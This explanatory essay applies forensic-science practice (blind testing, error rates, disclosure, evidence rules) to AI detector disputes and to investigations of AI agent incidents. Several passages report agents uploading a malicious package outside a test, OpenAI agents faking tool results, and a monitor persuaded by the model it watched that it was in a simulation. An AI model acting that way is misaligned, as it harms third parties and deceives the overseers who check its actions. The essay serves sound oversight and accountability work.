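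Picking the disputed essay out of six is weak evidence on its own. A reviewer who was guessing would pick it one time in six, so even if the reviewer always recognized machine writing, the likelihood ratio would be only about 6. A student with an unusual style might also stand out for innocent reasons.

An investigator who knows which model is accused can misread a transcript, for example by treating an ambiguous command as an attack because that model has attacked before. To prevent this, an administrator can replace the names of the model and its developer and withhold the outcome. The investigator then classifies the agent's actions from the commands and their results before reading its written reasoning. The investigator may still recognize the model's prose, so it is worth asking them to guess the model and recording the answer.

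### A second examiner who does not know the first answer

Several experts checked the Mayfield match and repeated the error. A second opinion is much less useful when the second examiner already knows the first one's conclusion, as was normal at the time.

In an ordinary firearms case at the Houston center, the second examiner can see the first examiner's notes and conclusions. In a blind verification, the manager hides them, and the two examiners compare results only after both have finished. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the examiners reached different conclusions in 8 of 40 blind verifications (20%) and resolved all eight in consultation.

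Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, found only one consultation over differing conclusions in a separate set of 51 firearms cases, which mostly went through the ordinary kind of check. The comparison is rough because the cases were different, examiners knew when they were doing a blind verification, and the laboratory introduced its consultation policy only in 2018. Even so, many disagreements seem to disappear when the second examiner can see the first answer.

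In an AI dispute, the two examiners should each submit a written conclusion to a third person before discussing the case with each other. If their conclusions differ, the report should include both originals and the one they later agreed on, because agreement reached through discussion is weaker evidence than independent agreement.

### Why announced tests understate error

Accredited laboratories already take proficiency tests, but most are open, meaning the analysts know they are being tested. Open tests are often easier than real cases, and analysts take more care over them. In a study of medical laboratories by the US Centers for Disease Control, most had perfect scores on open tests, but the same laboratories scored at least 27 percentage points lower when the samples were disguised as patients' specimens. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma* attributes the gap to special treatment, such as giving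 the test samples to the most experienced staff or analyzing them repeatedly.

A better method is to slip samples with known answers into ordinary casework. The Houston center began doing this in 2015 and aims for such samples to make up about 5% of its caseload. Its quality staff, who work separately from the analysts, invent a suspect using a fake-name website, prepare the evidence and send it through the police property room. Several police officers let them submit requests in the officers' names.

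Realistic samples for blind tests are hard to make. By the end of 2018, analysts at the Houston Forensic Science Center had completed 901 blind cases and correctly identified 51 as tests. Some had forms with handwriting too neat for a police officer, so the staff started writing with their weaker hand. One crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would hold it. The center gives analysts a gift card for spotting a test, charges them a dollar for a wrong guess, and uses their reasons for suspecting a test to improve later samples. The center's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026) shows roughly 360 blind submissions in 2025, against a goal of 348.

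Hundl and colleagues report that all 901 cases ended satisfactorily. By the rule of three, no errors in 901 cases would put the error rate below about 0.3%, but the 901 include 381 toxicology cases and only 25 firearms cases, and the limit for firearms alone is about 11%. An answer of "inconclusive" also counts as satisfactory if the center considers it technically sound. In the later firearms study, examiners made no false matches or false eliminations, but they answered "inconclusive" for 74% of pairs from different guns and 31% of pairs from the same gun. Many of the samples were deliberately difficult, so these percentages are probably higher than in real casework.

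The blind cases also tested the steps around the analysis. In one, both a supervisor and an analyst missed that the box for fingerprint work was ticked, so the center added another check. In another, an analyst correctly found methamphetamine in a sample that the answer key listed as pure cocaine. The quality staff had contaminated the sample.

### AI models as examiners

Companies increasingly use AI models to judge transcripts, but the text of a transcript can sway the model's judgment. Anthropic found that one of its monitors accepted a model's argument that it was in a simulated environment. A human examiner who read the suspect's explanation before the evidence could be swayed in the same way.

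AI graders have one advantage over people: a fresh copy has no memory of what another copy saw. An investigator can give one copy only the actions and their results, give another the written reasoning as well, and compare the verdicts. The copies share blind spots, so their agreement is not an independent second opinion.

Dror's kind of experiment is also easy to repeat on an AI grader. Suppose an investigator has the grader judge 200 transcripts twice, once under the accused model's name and once under another. Sixteen verdicts change, and 14 of those are harsher under the accused model's name. If the name made no difference, changes would be equally likely in either direction, and a split at least that lopsided would occur about once in 240 such experiments. The investigator should then remove the names or stop using the grader.

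### A design for a university

A university needs to test both its detector and the people who act on the scores. A conventional detector works the same way whether or not it is being tested, so the university can test it openly, as long as the essays go through its usual account and settings. An office outside the teaching departments and the disciplinary panel, such as the registrar's, should collect essays that students wrote under supervision. That office keeps the answer key and publishes a hash of it before testing starts, so that any later change to the answers can be detected.

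By the rule of three, 300 human-written essays with no false flags support a claim that the false-positive rate is below 1%. But this test is hard on good detectors. One with a true rate of 0.1% would still flag at least one of the 300 essays about 26% of the time. A larger test can allow a few mistakes and support the same claim:

| Human-written essays | False flags allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
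| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 0 | 4.9% | 74% |
| 473 | 1 | 5.0% | 92% |
| 628 | 2 | 5.0% | 97% |

The university must choose a row before it sees any results. If the detector exceeds the allowance, the university should stop using its scores in all open cases until the detector passes a test on new essays. The university should also repeat the test whenever the vendor updates the detector. A claim about a particular group needs its own sample. If only 30 of the 300 essays came from second-language writers and none of those were falsely flagged, the false-flag rate for that group could still be nearly 10%.

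Testing the panel requires disguised cases. A volunteer who wrote an essay under supervision can agree, as Dror's experts did, to be the subject of a test case within the next year. The key-holder puts together a realistic file with a detector flag and the teacher's suspicions, and the volunteer attends the interview and answers truthfully. Other volunteers submit essays that a model wrote, because otherwise a panel that cleared everyone would have a perfect record. The key-holder steps in before any penalty. If the panel finds against an honest volunteer, the university should pause cases that rest on similar evidence until it knows what went wrong.

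### A design for an incident team

A company searching its transcripts for misconduct can plant invented incidents among them. If the search finds all of 59 planted incidents, the company can say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of similar ones (a search that missed 5% would find all 59 with probability 0.95^59, or 4.8%). Finding four out of four, as Anthropic's second search did, shows with the same confidence only that the search misses fewer than about 53%.

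The planted transcripts must be in the original storage, before any filter is applied. Anthropic's first search overlooked a whole set of transcripts, and transcripts planted after that selection would not have exposed the gap. The team should also plant harmless transcripts that look suspicious, such as hacking exercises on properly isolated networks, to measure false alarms.

Someone who neither built the agent nor runs the search, such as an outside evaluator, should hold the key. Anthropic has already given METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks to investigate its incidents. If the search misses any of the 59 seeds, the company should withdraw any statement that it found nothing more, publish the number missed, and search again with an improved method and new seeds.

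Some AI models notice when a transcript is fabricated, much as analysts in Houston recognized test cases by their neat handwriting. Transcripts of real runs on isolated systems therefore make better test items than invented transcripts. Reviewers, human or AI, should say when they suspect an item is a test, and the report should count those items separately.

### Cost, secrecy and small caseloads

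Labor is a larger expense in blind testing than supplies. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a program needs at least two full-time staff. In 2018 the Houston center spent about $30,000 on supplies for blind samples, nearly all of it on blood tubes, and about $28,000 on open tests. The FBI's fingerprint researchers thought that inserting physical samples into many laboratories' casework would be "complex to the point of infeasibility". Essays and transcripts are electronic, so they are easy to copy and deliver, but making them realistic still takes skilled work.

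Secret testing can also seem unfair to staff, so the usual practice is to tell them that disguised tests will come, but not when. Secrecy creates a different problem for software, because a vendor may keep the essays it receives and train its next detector on them. The university can forbid this by contract, but using fresh essays for each test is safer.

Small caseloads are the hardest problem. Dutch police slipped 21 blind cases into their firearms examiners' work in 2015 and 2016, alongside 779 real ones, and the examiners recognized three as tests. The researchers didn't estimate an error rate from so few cases. A panel that hears 100 cases a year and follows Houston's 5% target would get five test cases, and five correct decisions are compatible with an error rate of up to 45%. Twelve universities could pool 60 cases, and no errors in 60 would lower that limit to about 5%. But a pooled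 figure describes any one panel only if all twelve follow much the same procedure. A small program can still find faults worth fixing, such as the missed tick box in Houston, but its members shouldn't quote an error rate from it.

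## What a forensic report on AI must disclose

An error rate from a blind test helps an accused person only if the report on their case gives enough detail for another expert to check that the rate applies. That expert may also want to repeat the examination, run a test that the examiner skipped, or show that a different explanation fits equally well. To do so, they need the following:

| The report should disclose | Reason |
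| --- | --- |
| Each tool and its exact version, including any AI model that sorted or summarized the evidence | Error rates belong to a version, and the next one may behave differently |
| Settings and threshold, and when the examiner chose them | Someone who picks the threshold after seeing the score can turn almost any score into a flag |
| The full output | A label such as "AI" hides the score, and a score for the whole text hides which passages the tool could not assess |
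| The alternatives considered | A flag can be strong evidence against unaided writing and nearly worthless against AI polishing |
| The validation data, and how closely it matches the case | The other side can then argue that the match is poor |
| Every test run, including those that found nothing | Otherwise the examiner can report only the tests that worked |
| How the examiner obtained and stored the evidence | Stray text in a file can change a detector's label, and an agent's logs may have gone through many hands |
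| The limits of the conclusion | Readers tend to treat a finding about a text as a finding about a person |

Leaving out the tests that found nothing can reverse a report's conclusion even if everything else in the report is true. Suppose three detectors each flag 95% of AI essays and 1% of human ones, with independent errors. One flags an essay and the other two clear it. The flag alone has a likelihood ratio of 95 in favor of AI authorship. Each clearance has a ratio of 0.05 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.05, so the combined ratio is about 0.24, which favors human authorship by about 4 to 1. Real detectors share some errors, so an expert would have to adjust this figure, but they can't do that without knowing about the other two runs.

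Investigators must also disclose the AI assistants they used. Anthropic disclosed that its staff could not manually check every classification its AI graders made, and advised readers to rely more on comparisons between conditions than on any single rate. Greenblatt and two METR colleagues, who investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI, reported that one of their analysis agents had missed a large amount of data and that another had invented differences between two datasets. They also disclosed, as a human expert with the same history would have to, that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the misconduct under investigation.

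### The forensic standards

Two documents for forensic laboratories cover most of this list. ISO 21043 is an international standard in five parts, on vocabulary, the collection and storage of items, analysis, interpretation, and reporting. ISO published the parts on analysis, interpretation and reporting in 2025. The guideline on evaluative reporting that the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) issued in 2015 is narrower. It covers reports that weigh findings for a court, and it has four requirements:

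- **Balance:** the examiner considers the findings under at least two competing propositions.
- **Logic:** the examiner reports how probable the findings are under each proposition, and leaves the probability of the propositions themselves to the court.
- **Robustness:** the opinion has a basis in data or expertise that can withstand cross-examination.
- **Transparency:** a reader can trace how the examiner got from the findings to the opinion.

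The alternatives in the table belong under balance, the validation data under robustness, and most of the other items under transparency. Both documents also distinguish evaluative opinions from investigative ones, which only suggest explanations to look into. A teacher who asks for a student's drafts because of a detector flag is using the flag as an investigative lead. It is a problem if somebody later presents the flag as an evaluative opinion.

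Neither document binds a university or an AI company, and neither addresses the fact that examiners often can't reach the AI system itself. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend recording that gap in the report and grading each claim separately. In their financial example, the firm's report combines the provider's high-confidence finding with the firm's own findings at medium and low confidence. Their list of possible causes includes a model that produced a harmful output while working as built, without any attack. They present their framework as a starting point and have not tested it on real investigations.

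### Two bad sentences rewritten

"The software found the essay to be 100% AI-generated" leaves out nearly everything in the table and misstates what the score means. With invented numbers, a defensible version would be:

> On March 3 the examiner ran the file that the student submitted on February 27 through Detector X, version 4.2, at its default settings. The file scored 100%, which means the software classed all the text it could score as AI-like. In a test on supervised history essays from this university, the same version gave that result for 3 of 600 essays that students wrote unaided and 540 of 600 that models wrote. The result is about 180 times as probable if a model wrote the essay as if the student wrote it unaided. With so few false flags, the true ratio could be from about 60 to 900. The software also gave this result for 120 of 200 essays that students wrote and a model polished,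 so it barely distinguishes these from essays that a model wrote. The examiner did not test essays by students who had a tutor's help. Two other detectors scored the essay 0%, and the examiner has no error rates for them on such essays. These results do not show who used a model or whether the course allowed it.

The 180 compares how probable the evidence is under two hypotheses. Reporting it as "It is 180 times more likely that a model wrote the essay" swaps the probability of the evidence for the probability of the accusation, which also depends on the base rate. Lawyers call this error the prosecutor's fallacy. For readers who want words instead of numbers, ENFSI's guideline gives an example of a verbal scale, on which 180 is "moderately strong support". The ratio between ghostwriting and polishing here, 1.5, is too low even for "weak support".

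An equally bad sentence about an agent's motive would be "The agent attacked the company because it believed it was in a simulation", which is close to what Anthropic first said about its own incidents. For the attack in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package, Anthropic's later experiments would support something like this:

> The agent's written reasoning usually described its surroundings as simulated. The examiners added signs that its target was real and re-ran the agent from two points in the transcript. It acted outside the exercise about as often as before. Telling it explicitly that the target was live stopped it from taking its original route. These results are more likely if the agent would continue unless it was certain of doing harm than if it attacked because of an honest mistake about its surroundings. The reruns began partway through the transcript, so earlier misconduct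 may have influenced them. An AI grader classified the results. The examiners draw no conclusion about whether the agent knew that its target was real.

A full report would add the number of reruns, the exact text of each edit and the grader's instructions.

### Trade secrets and DNA software

A vendor may refuse to disclose some of the items in the table. American courts have faced this problem in cases about probabilistic genotyping, in which software analyzes a DNA sample from several people and calculates a likelihood ratio for whether a suspect contributed to it. Defendants have asked to see the source code, and courts have disagreed with each other about whether to allow it.

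In *People v. Chubbs* (2015), a California appeals court overturned an order to hand over the code of the program TrueAllele, because the defendant had not shown a specific need that outweighed the trade secret. In *United States v. Johnson* (2016), a federal judge in New York ordered the city's medical examiner to give the defense the code of its program, FST. Nathaniel Adams, the defense's expert, found that the program could leave some of the DNA data out of its calculation without its users necessarily knowing. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered access to TrueAllele's code under a protective order. A year later, in *People v. Wakefield*, New York's highest court upheld a conviction although the defense had never seen the code, and held that the code was not a witness whom the defendant had a right to confront.

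Vendors oppose disclosing their code partly because a rival could copy it. They also argue that reading code is a poor way to check whether a program works. Mark Perlin, who co-founded the company that makes TrueAllele, estimated that one person would need eight and a half years to read the program's 170,000 lines. Laboratories can instead run it on DNA mixtures of known composition and count its errors. Makers of AI detectors can also argue that anyone who learned how their software works could evade it.

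The defense argues that validation studies cover only some situations, and that developers had done most of the studies of DNA-mixture software themselves when PCAST reviewed them in 2016. The FST case shows that reading the code can expose something the program's users had missed.

Examining the code would probably reveal less about an AI detector than it did about FST. Adams could find the rule that dropped data because a programmer had written it. A detector's behavior comes mostly from weights learned in training, which an expert can't read line by line. The defense would learn more if it were allowed to test several hundred texts of its choice on the version that flagged the essay. The vendor would not have to reveal its code or weights, and a judge or university could limit the number of runs and keep the results confidential so that nobody could use them to develop a humanizer. Students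 can already do some of this testing on detectors that offer individual accounts, but Turnitin sells mainly to institutions.

Testing access is useless if the version no longer exists. If Pangram 3.3.2 flagged a student's work before that version was retired, the student may have no way to test it. A vendor whose scores people use in disciplinary cases should keep each retired version available until those cases and any appeals are over. If the vendor won't, the report should say that the error rate in that case is unknown.

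### Companies that investigate themselves

When an AI company investigates its own model, it holds most of the evidence and has a stake in the result. AISI was in a similar position with its July test, although it was accountable for the test rather than the models.

AISI published its report a week after discovering the incident. Its run counts let outsiders calculate rates and criticize them. The report also disclosed AISI's own mistakes and did not claim to know what the agent believed. Anthropic made such a claim in July and withdrew it in September, in a more thorough assessment that described the weaknesses of each method. That assessment included the full transcript of the Mythos 5 attack, so others can recheck that run. For the other six runs, readers mostly have excerpts that Anthropic chose.

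Outside investigators can reduce this dependence. METR's investigation of the Anthropic incidents covers transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents, and Anthropic allows its employees to share confidential information. The investigation is set to last eight weeks, but the parties can extend it. As of November 23, METR's list of updates showed no report from this investigation, but the list is incomplete, since it omits the OpenAI report that METR published in August. AISI said in August that it was still settling the scope of a METR review of AISI's own incident.

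The OpenAI investigation is therefore the best guide to what such agreements produce. The parties agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI asked to add. The scope excluded whether the behavior was part of a broader pattern, how it arose in training, and how good OpenAI's own investigation was. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the scope and terms of the work. Greenblatt and colleagues quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning in a private report. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public report, so they paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases.

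METR took no payment for the investigation, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. The investigators also disclosed that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some of their judgments in drafting and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions, and they deserve credit for disclosing this pressure. But a body that companies could not refuse, as airlines can't refuse US air-crash investigators, would have less reason to worry about discouraging them.

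According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company brought in outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. That statement is useful only as far as it specifies which findings the advisers checked and how. The METR and Redwood investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it was published and did not try to confirm it, so their involvement is not an endorsement.

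### When redaction is reasonable

Companies have good reasons to withhold some evidence. A transcript of a successful attack may contain working exploits, stolen credentials or the victim's data, and details of a company's monitoring could help other attackers. Commercial reasons are harder to assess. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the purpose was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". People worried about a race between AI companies might welcome that, but a company protecting its lead would do the same, and readers can't tell how much each motive contributed.

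METR discloses redactions without revealing their content. Its agreement allowed it to state whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It could also share its highest-level conclusions, even unwelcome ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers can therefore tell how much they are relying on METR's judgment, but they can't check it, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

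Whether a redaction misleads depends mostly on whether the missing evidence supports or weakens the report's conclusion. METR (2025) found the redactions in an earlier Anthropic report justified on balance and accurately marked. A year later, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had access to the internal version for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outside reviewer should therefore report whether the withheld evidence strengthens or weakens the conclusion, which usually reveals nothing that a competitor could use.

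Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of that review. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. But if a company does veto a review, the public may never learn that the review took place, just as an accuser's report may omit detector runs that found nothing. Announcing each outside review before it starts, as Anthropic did with METR's investigation of its four incidents, largely solves this problem, because people will notice if no report follows.

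Reviewers can also have private reasons for confidence, and the report should disclose them. In a March review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would be less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Readers can take that into account when applying the conclusion to an unreleased model.

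### What incident-reporting laws require

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to property and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. Providers must generally report within 15 days of learning of the incident, but within ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They may send an incomplete report first and must then investigate.

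Article 73 does not require providers to attach logs or transcripts, but other articles allow the authorities to demand logs, documentation and training data, and source code if other ways of checking the system prove insufficient. The authorities must protect trade secrets, so a person harmed by the system does not automatically receive the evidence. Because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules, Article 73 will probably have little effect before December 2027. Article 55 already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

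California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must give only the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. SB 53 doesn't require transcripts or a root-cause analysis, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

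It is also unclear whether SB 53 covers incidents like those of July 2026. Most of its incident categories involve death, injury or a catastrophe. One covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to elicit such behavior and only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents faked tool results, which might qualify. Anthropic's incidents probably don't qualify, because it found no sign that Claude had tried to conceal anything.

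SB 53 has a better rule for redaction. Developers may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive material from certain safety documents they are required to publish. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. Extending that rule to incident reports would preserve evidence that a court might later need.

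METR wants companies to do more than these laws require, though they are free to decline. According to The Decoder, it proposes that they systematically log all incidents of agent misbehavior and investigate the most serious in depth, with independent researchers doing the work or at least reviewing it.

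## How courts, universities and investigators decide

How much a forensic report affects a dispute depends on the decision-maker's rules. American judges can keep unreliable expert evidence from a jury. University panels seldom have such a rule, so they usually see a detector score even when little is known about its errors. Unlike courts and university panels, incident investigators may not be judging anyone.

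### How American courts screen expert evidence

The older American test comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a federal appeals court refused to admit the results of an early lie detection test based on blood pressure. The court required a scientific method to be generally accepted in its field. New York, Pennsylvania and several other states still use versions of this test. In *State v. Puloka* (2024), a trial judge in Washington State used it to exclude a phone video that the defense had sharpened with AI software, because forensic video analysts did not generally accept the technique.

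The result of a *Frye* test depends on whom the judge counts as part of the field. Forensic dentists, for example, accepted bite-mark identification for decades. AI detection is generally accepted if the field consists of the people who make and buy detectors, but it might not be if the field also includes statisticians.

In 1993 the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision replaced the *Frye* standard in federal courts. Judges consider whether a method can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, its error rate, the standards that control its use, and whether specialists accept it. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which sets out the resulting requirements, an expert's testimony must help the jury, rest on enough facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect a reliable application of them to the case. The last two requirements resemble what PCAST calls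 foundational validity and validity as applied.

A December 2023 amendment to Rule 702 states that the party offering an expert must show that each of the rule's requirements is more likely than not met. Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts the evidence rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that many courts had been leaving these questions to the jury. Suppose an examiner has measured a detector's errors only on unaided essays, and the student in the case had a tutor. A judge who leaves that gap for the jury to weigh will admit the result and let the other side cross-examine. Under the amended rule, the examiner's side must persuade the judge that the method works on tutored essays. The judge decides only whether the method is probably reliable, not whether a model probably wrote the essay.

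### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 may not apply if a party has an ordinary witness, instead of an expert, read out what the software displayed. Furman gives the example of facial recognition evidence from someone who merely "pressed the button". A teacher who tells a jury about a detector score would be in the same position.

In August 2025 the committee published a proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The rule would require a party offering "machine-generated" evidence without an expert to meet Rule 702's requirements if the same evidence would count as expert testimony coming from a person. The comment period closed on February 16, 2026. Of the 59 written comments received by then, 3 supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

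Supporters of the rule argue that an opinion should have to meet the same standard of reliability whatever form it is offered in. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule because AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, told the committee that such evidence is already appearing in criminal cases. In her example, a plain copy of a phone's contents may need no expert, but the output of an AI tool that searches the copy for patterns or relationships is an opinion. Civil and criminal litigators have warned that judges already accept AI evidence at face value, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

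The Justice Department wants no rule at all, arguing in its letter that Rule 707 "is likely to create problems where few problems currently exist" because judges can already exclude bad evidence. It also worried that the rule would catch ordinary technologies that combine AI with other software. The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, objected that the text would probably encourage unreliable evidence (*WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI*, 2026). Other critics warned that the rule could do this by letting AI evidence into court without an expert to support it.

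Much of the disagreement is about how often AI opinions already reach juries without an expert. Defenders cite examples, while the department thinks the problem has yet to appear. Neither side has a count, and one would be hard to make because unchallenged evidence is rarely mentioned in published rulings.

On May 7, 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule. It revised the draft to cover "artificial intelligence" instead of "machine-generated" evidence and to require notice to the other side. The new draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, but would allow other proof in exceptional circumstances, such as convincing validation tests. According to the draft's explanatory note, judges would usually consider:

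- whether the training data represents the people involved in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- what records the system keeps, and whether someone can reproduce the output
- whether independent groups have evaluated it, and whether they and the opponent can get access to it
- whether the opponent knows enough about how it works

A detector whose maker has retired the relevant version would do badly on the third and fourth points. The note also advises judges to exclude, in most cases, the output of systems whose reasoning nobody can explain, which include most AI detectors. The exception is when an expert explains the training and shows, for example through validation studies, that the error rate is low. This is close to PCAST's approach to fingerprint examiners, but the note doesn't define a low error rate or specify which alternative explanation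 the rate should cover. Pangram's error rate was under about 1% on unaided abstracts and 64% on polished ones, and a lawyer could quote either.

Under the draft, the expert who satisfies the judge before trial doesn't have to testify to the jury, so the opponent may have nobody to cross-examine. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a corporate defense group, asked the committee in its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* to consider whether a jury can meaningfully test such evidence. A version that required an expert at trial would solve this, but the committee preferred the middle option.

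The committee planned to discuss its AI rules with engineers and litigators at a small conference, which Lexvisio (2026) dates to October 15, 2026. Before then, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

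### Recordings that may be fake

Rule 901 covers a different question, whether an item is what the party offering it says it is. The party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the item genuine, and a witness who recognizes the voice on a recording is often enough. Even a judge who thinks a recording is only 40% likely to be genuine should admit it if a reasonable jury could believe the witness.

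Courts have disagreed about what to do when someone alleges a deepfake. The minutes attached to Furman's report describe a New York appeals court that excluded a video as an inadequately authenticated deepfake. The dissent objected that the majority was making parties prove in every case that a video wasn't fake. A federal court in Virginia instead accepted a witness's testimony as sufficient authentication, even though the challenge was credible.

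In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), California judge Victoria Kolakowski concluded that the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake of a witness and ended their lawsuit. She relied on evidence anyone could check, including the speaker's unnatural face and voice and metadata that didn't fit the phone said to have recorded the video. Such clues will probably become rarer as generators improve.

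The committee has a draft Rule 901(c) that it could propose if deepfakes become common in court. Under the draft, a party who alleges that generative AI fabricated an item would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party offering the item would then have to convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. In the 40% example, the judge would exclude the recording.

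The first step is to produce evidence of fabrication, and Elizabeth Shapiro, who represents the Justice Department on the committee, asked how anyone could do that if the best deepfakes are undetectable. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's rules, suggested looking at where a file came from, such as the device that held it. Furman thought a defendant might meet the test easily, for example with a sworn statement that someone else was in the video. If a sworn denial is enough, defendants could trigger the inquiry in many cases that involve video, but if it isn't, victims of good fakes may have nothing else to offer.

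The committee decided to wait partly because of a survey of federal trial judges. Of the 931 who responded (45% of those asked), only 15 had encountered a deepfake challenge. The survey counted only challenges, so a fake that fooled everyone would not appear in it. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake Evidence* (2026) reports that Meta joined OpenAI in warning the courts about the problem.

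There is also evidence that the people in a courtroom can't reliably recognize AI-generated material themselves. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) carries the abstract of an experiment in which 1,783 adults, including judges and lawyers, sorted 28 images, videos, recordings and texts into real and AI-generated. They did slightly worse than chance, and legal training didn't help. They tended to accept synthetic images and audio as real, and to dismiss real video and text as fake. Capra had argued that judges would improve with experience, but they can improve only if they learn of their mistakes, which trials rarely reveal.

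Wang and colleagues propose an easier first step than the draft rule's. A party challenging evidence would only have to give a specific reason to suspect AI, and the other side would then have to prove the evidence authentic. Judges would routinely consider detectors, provenance records, chain of custody and experts, and no single tool would be decisive.

Making evidence easier to challenge also makes it easier to cast doubt on genuine evidence. The draft rule's note cites *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a federal case from New York in which the judge overturned a verdict because the defense lawyer had told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were manufactured.

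### Ontario's draft rules and the English presumption

Ontario has gone further than the American committee. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) describes two draft rules that the province's civil rules committee has sent to the attorney general. The first would let a court require a party relying on AI output to identify the system, its training data, the inputs and prompts, and the evidence that it is valid and reliable. The second would have judges presume that AI-generated material is inadmissible if the party did not disclose its origin. That presumption applies only once someone has established that AI made the material, so it doesn't help anyone detect a fake.

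Prompts caused the most difficulty because they can reveal a lawyer's strategy. Peter Lauwers, the judge who chairs the Ontario committee, points out that asking an AI system to compare a worker's productivity with colleagues' may give a different answer from asking about the worker's lack of productivity. The draft wouldn't force a party to disclose its prompts, but a judge could exclude the evidence if the party withheld them. Prompts would also matter when an investigator uses an AI model to read an agent's transcripts, since asking the model to "find the attack" presupposes that there was one.

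An English statute of 1984 required prosecutors and others who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, considered this requirement useless, and Parliament repealed it in 1999. Courts then presumed, under common law, that a computer had been working properly unless someone produced evidence that it had not. Postmasters therefore had to find faults in the Post Office's Horizon software when only the Post Office and Fujitsu had the records.

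In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption. A new rule that covered every text message would make routine trials slow and expensive, but if it covered only complex software, lawyers would argue about what counts as complex. In 2020 a group of lawyers and computer scientists that included the barrister Paul Marshall had proposed a two-stage process. A party relying on a computer record would first disclose the system's known faults and how it managed them. The party would have to prove that the system was reliable only if the disclosure gave reason for doubt.

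Marshall's group and the American committee would both shift the burden of proof after an initial step. The English proposal would first require the party with the records to disclose them, while the American draft Rule 901(c) would first require the challenger to produce evidence, perhaps without access to any records. The English approach suits disputes about an agent's logs much better, because the company that runs the agent usually knows about the gaps and bugs in its logging.

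### What judges decided about accused students

University panels don't have to follow the rules of evidence. Judges who review their decisions usually ask whether the university gave the student a fair chance to respond, followed its own rules and had a reasonable basis for its finding, rather than deciding again whether the student cheated. As a result, the best-known cases don't settle how accurate AI detectors are.

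Newby's case against Adelphi University is the clearest win for a student. But the judge, Marber, ruled on Adelphi's reasons and procedure, so another university could use the same Turnitin score against another student and win in court if it explained its reasoning and had the appeal decided by someone who hadn't made the original decision.

The University of Minnesota expelled Haishan Yang from a doctoral program after professors concluded that he had used AI on an exam in 2024. They compared his answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same questions and pointed to similarities, including an abbreviation, PCO, that they considered unusual in the field. Yang denied using AI and challenged the expulsion in court as unfair. He lost, but that doesn't mean a judge endorsed this method of comparison. The method needs a control because any good answer to an exam question will share some content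 with ChatGPT's. The professors could have measured how closely other students' answers, or answers to similar questions from before 2022, resembled ChatGPT's.

Thierry Rignol, a business student at Yale, sued in 2025 over a one-year suspension. According to his complaint, the school ran his exam through GPTZero but suspended him for not being forthcoming with the committee that investigated him. A federal judge denied him a preliminary injunction, an early order that would have protected his position until trial. To get one, plaintiffs must generally show that they are likely to win and that they would otherwise suffer harm that money couldn't repair later. A denial therefore doesn't settle whether the accusation or GPTZero's result was correct.

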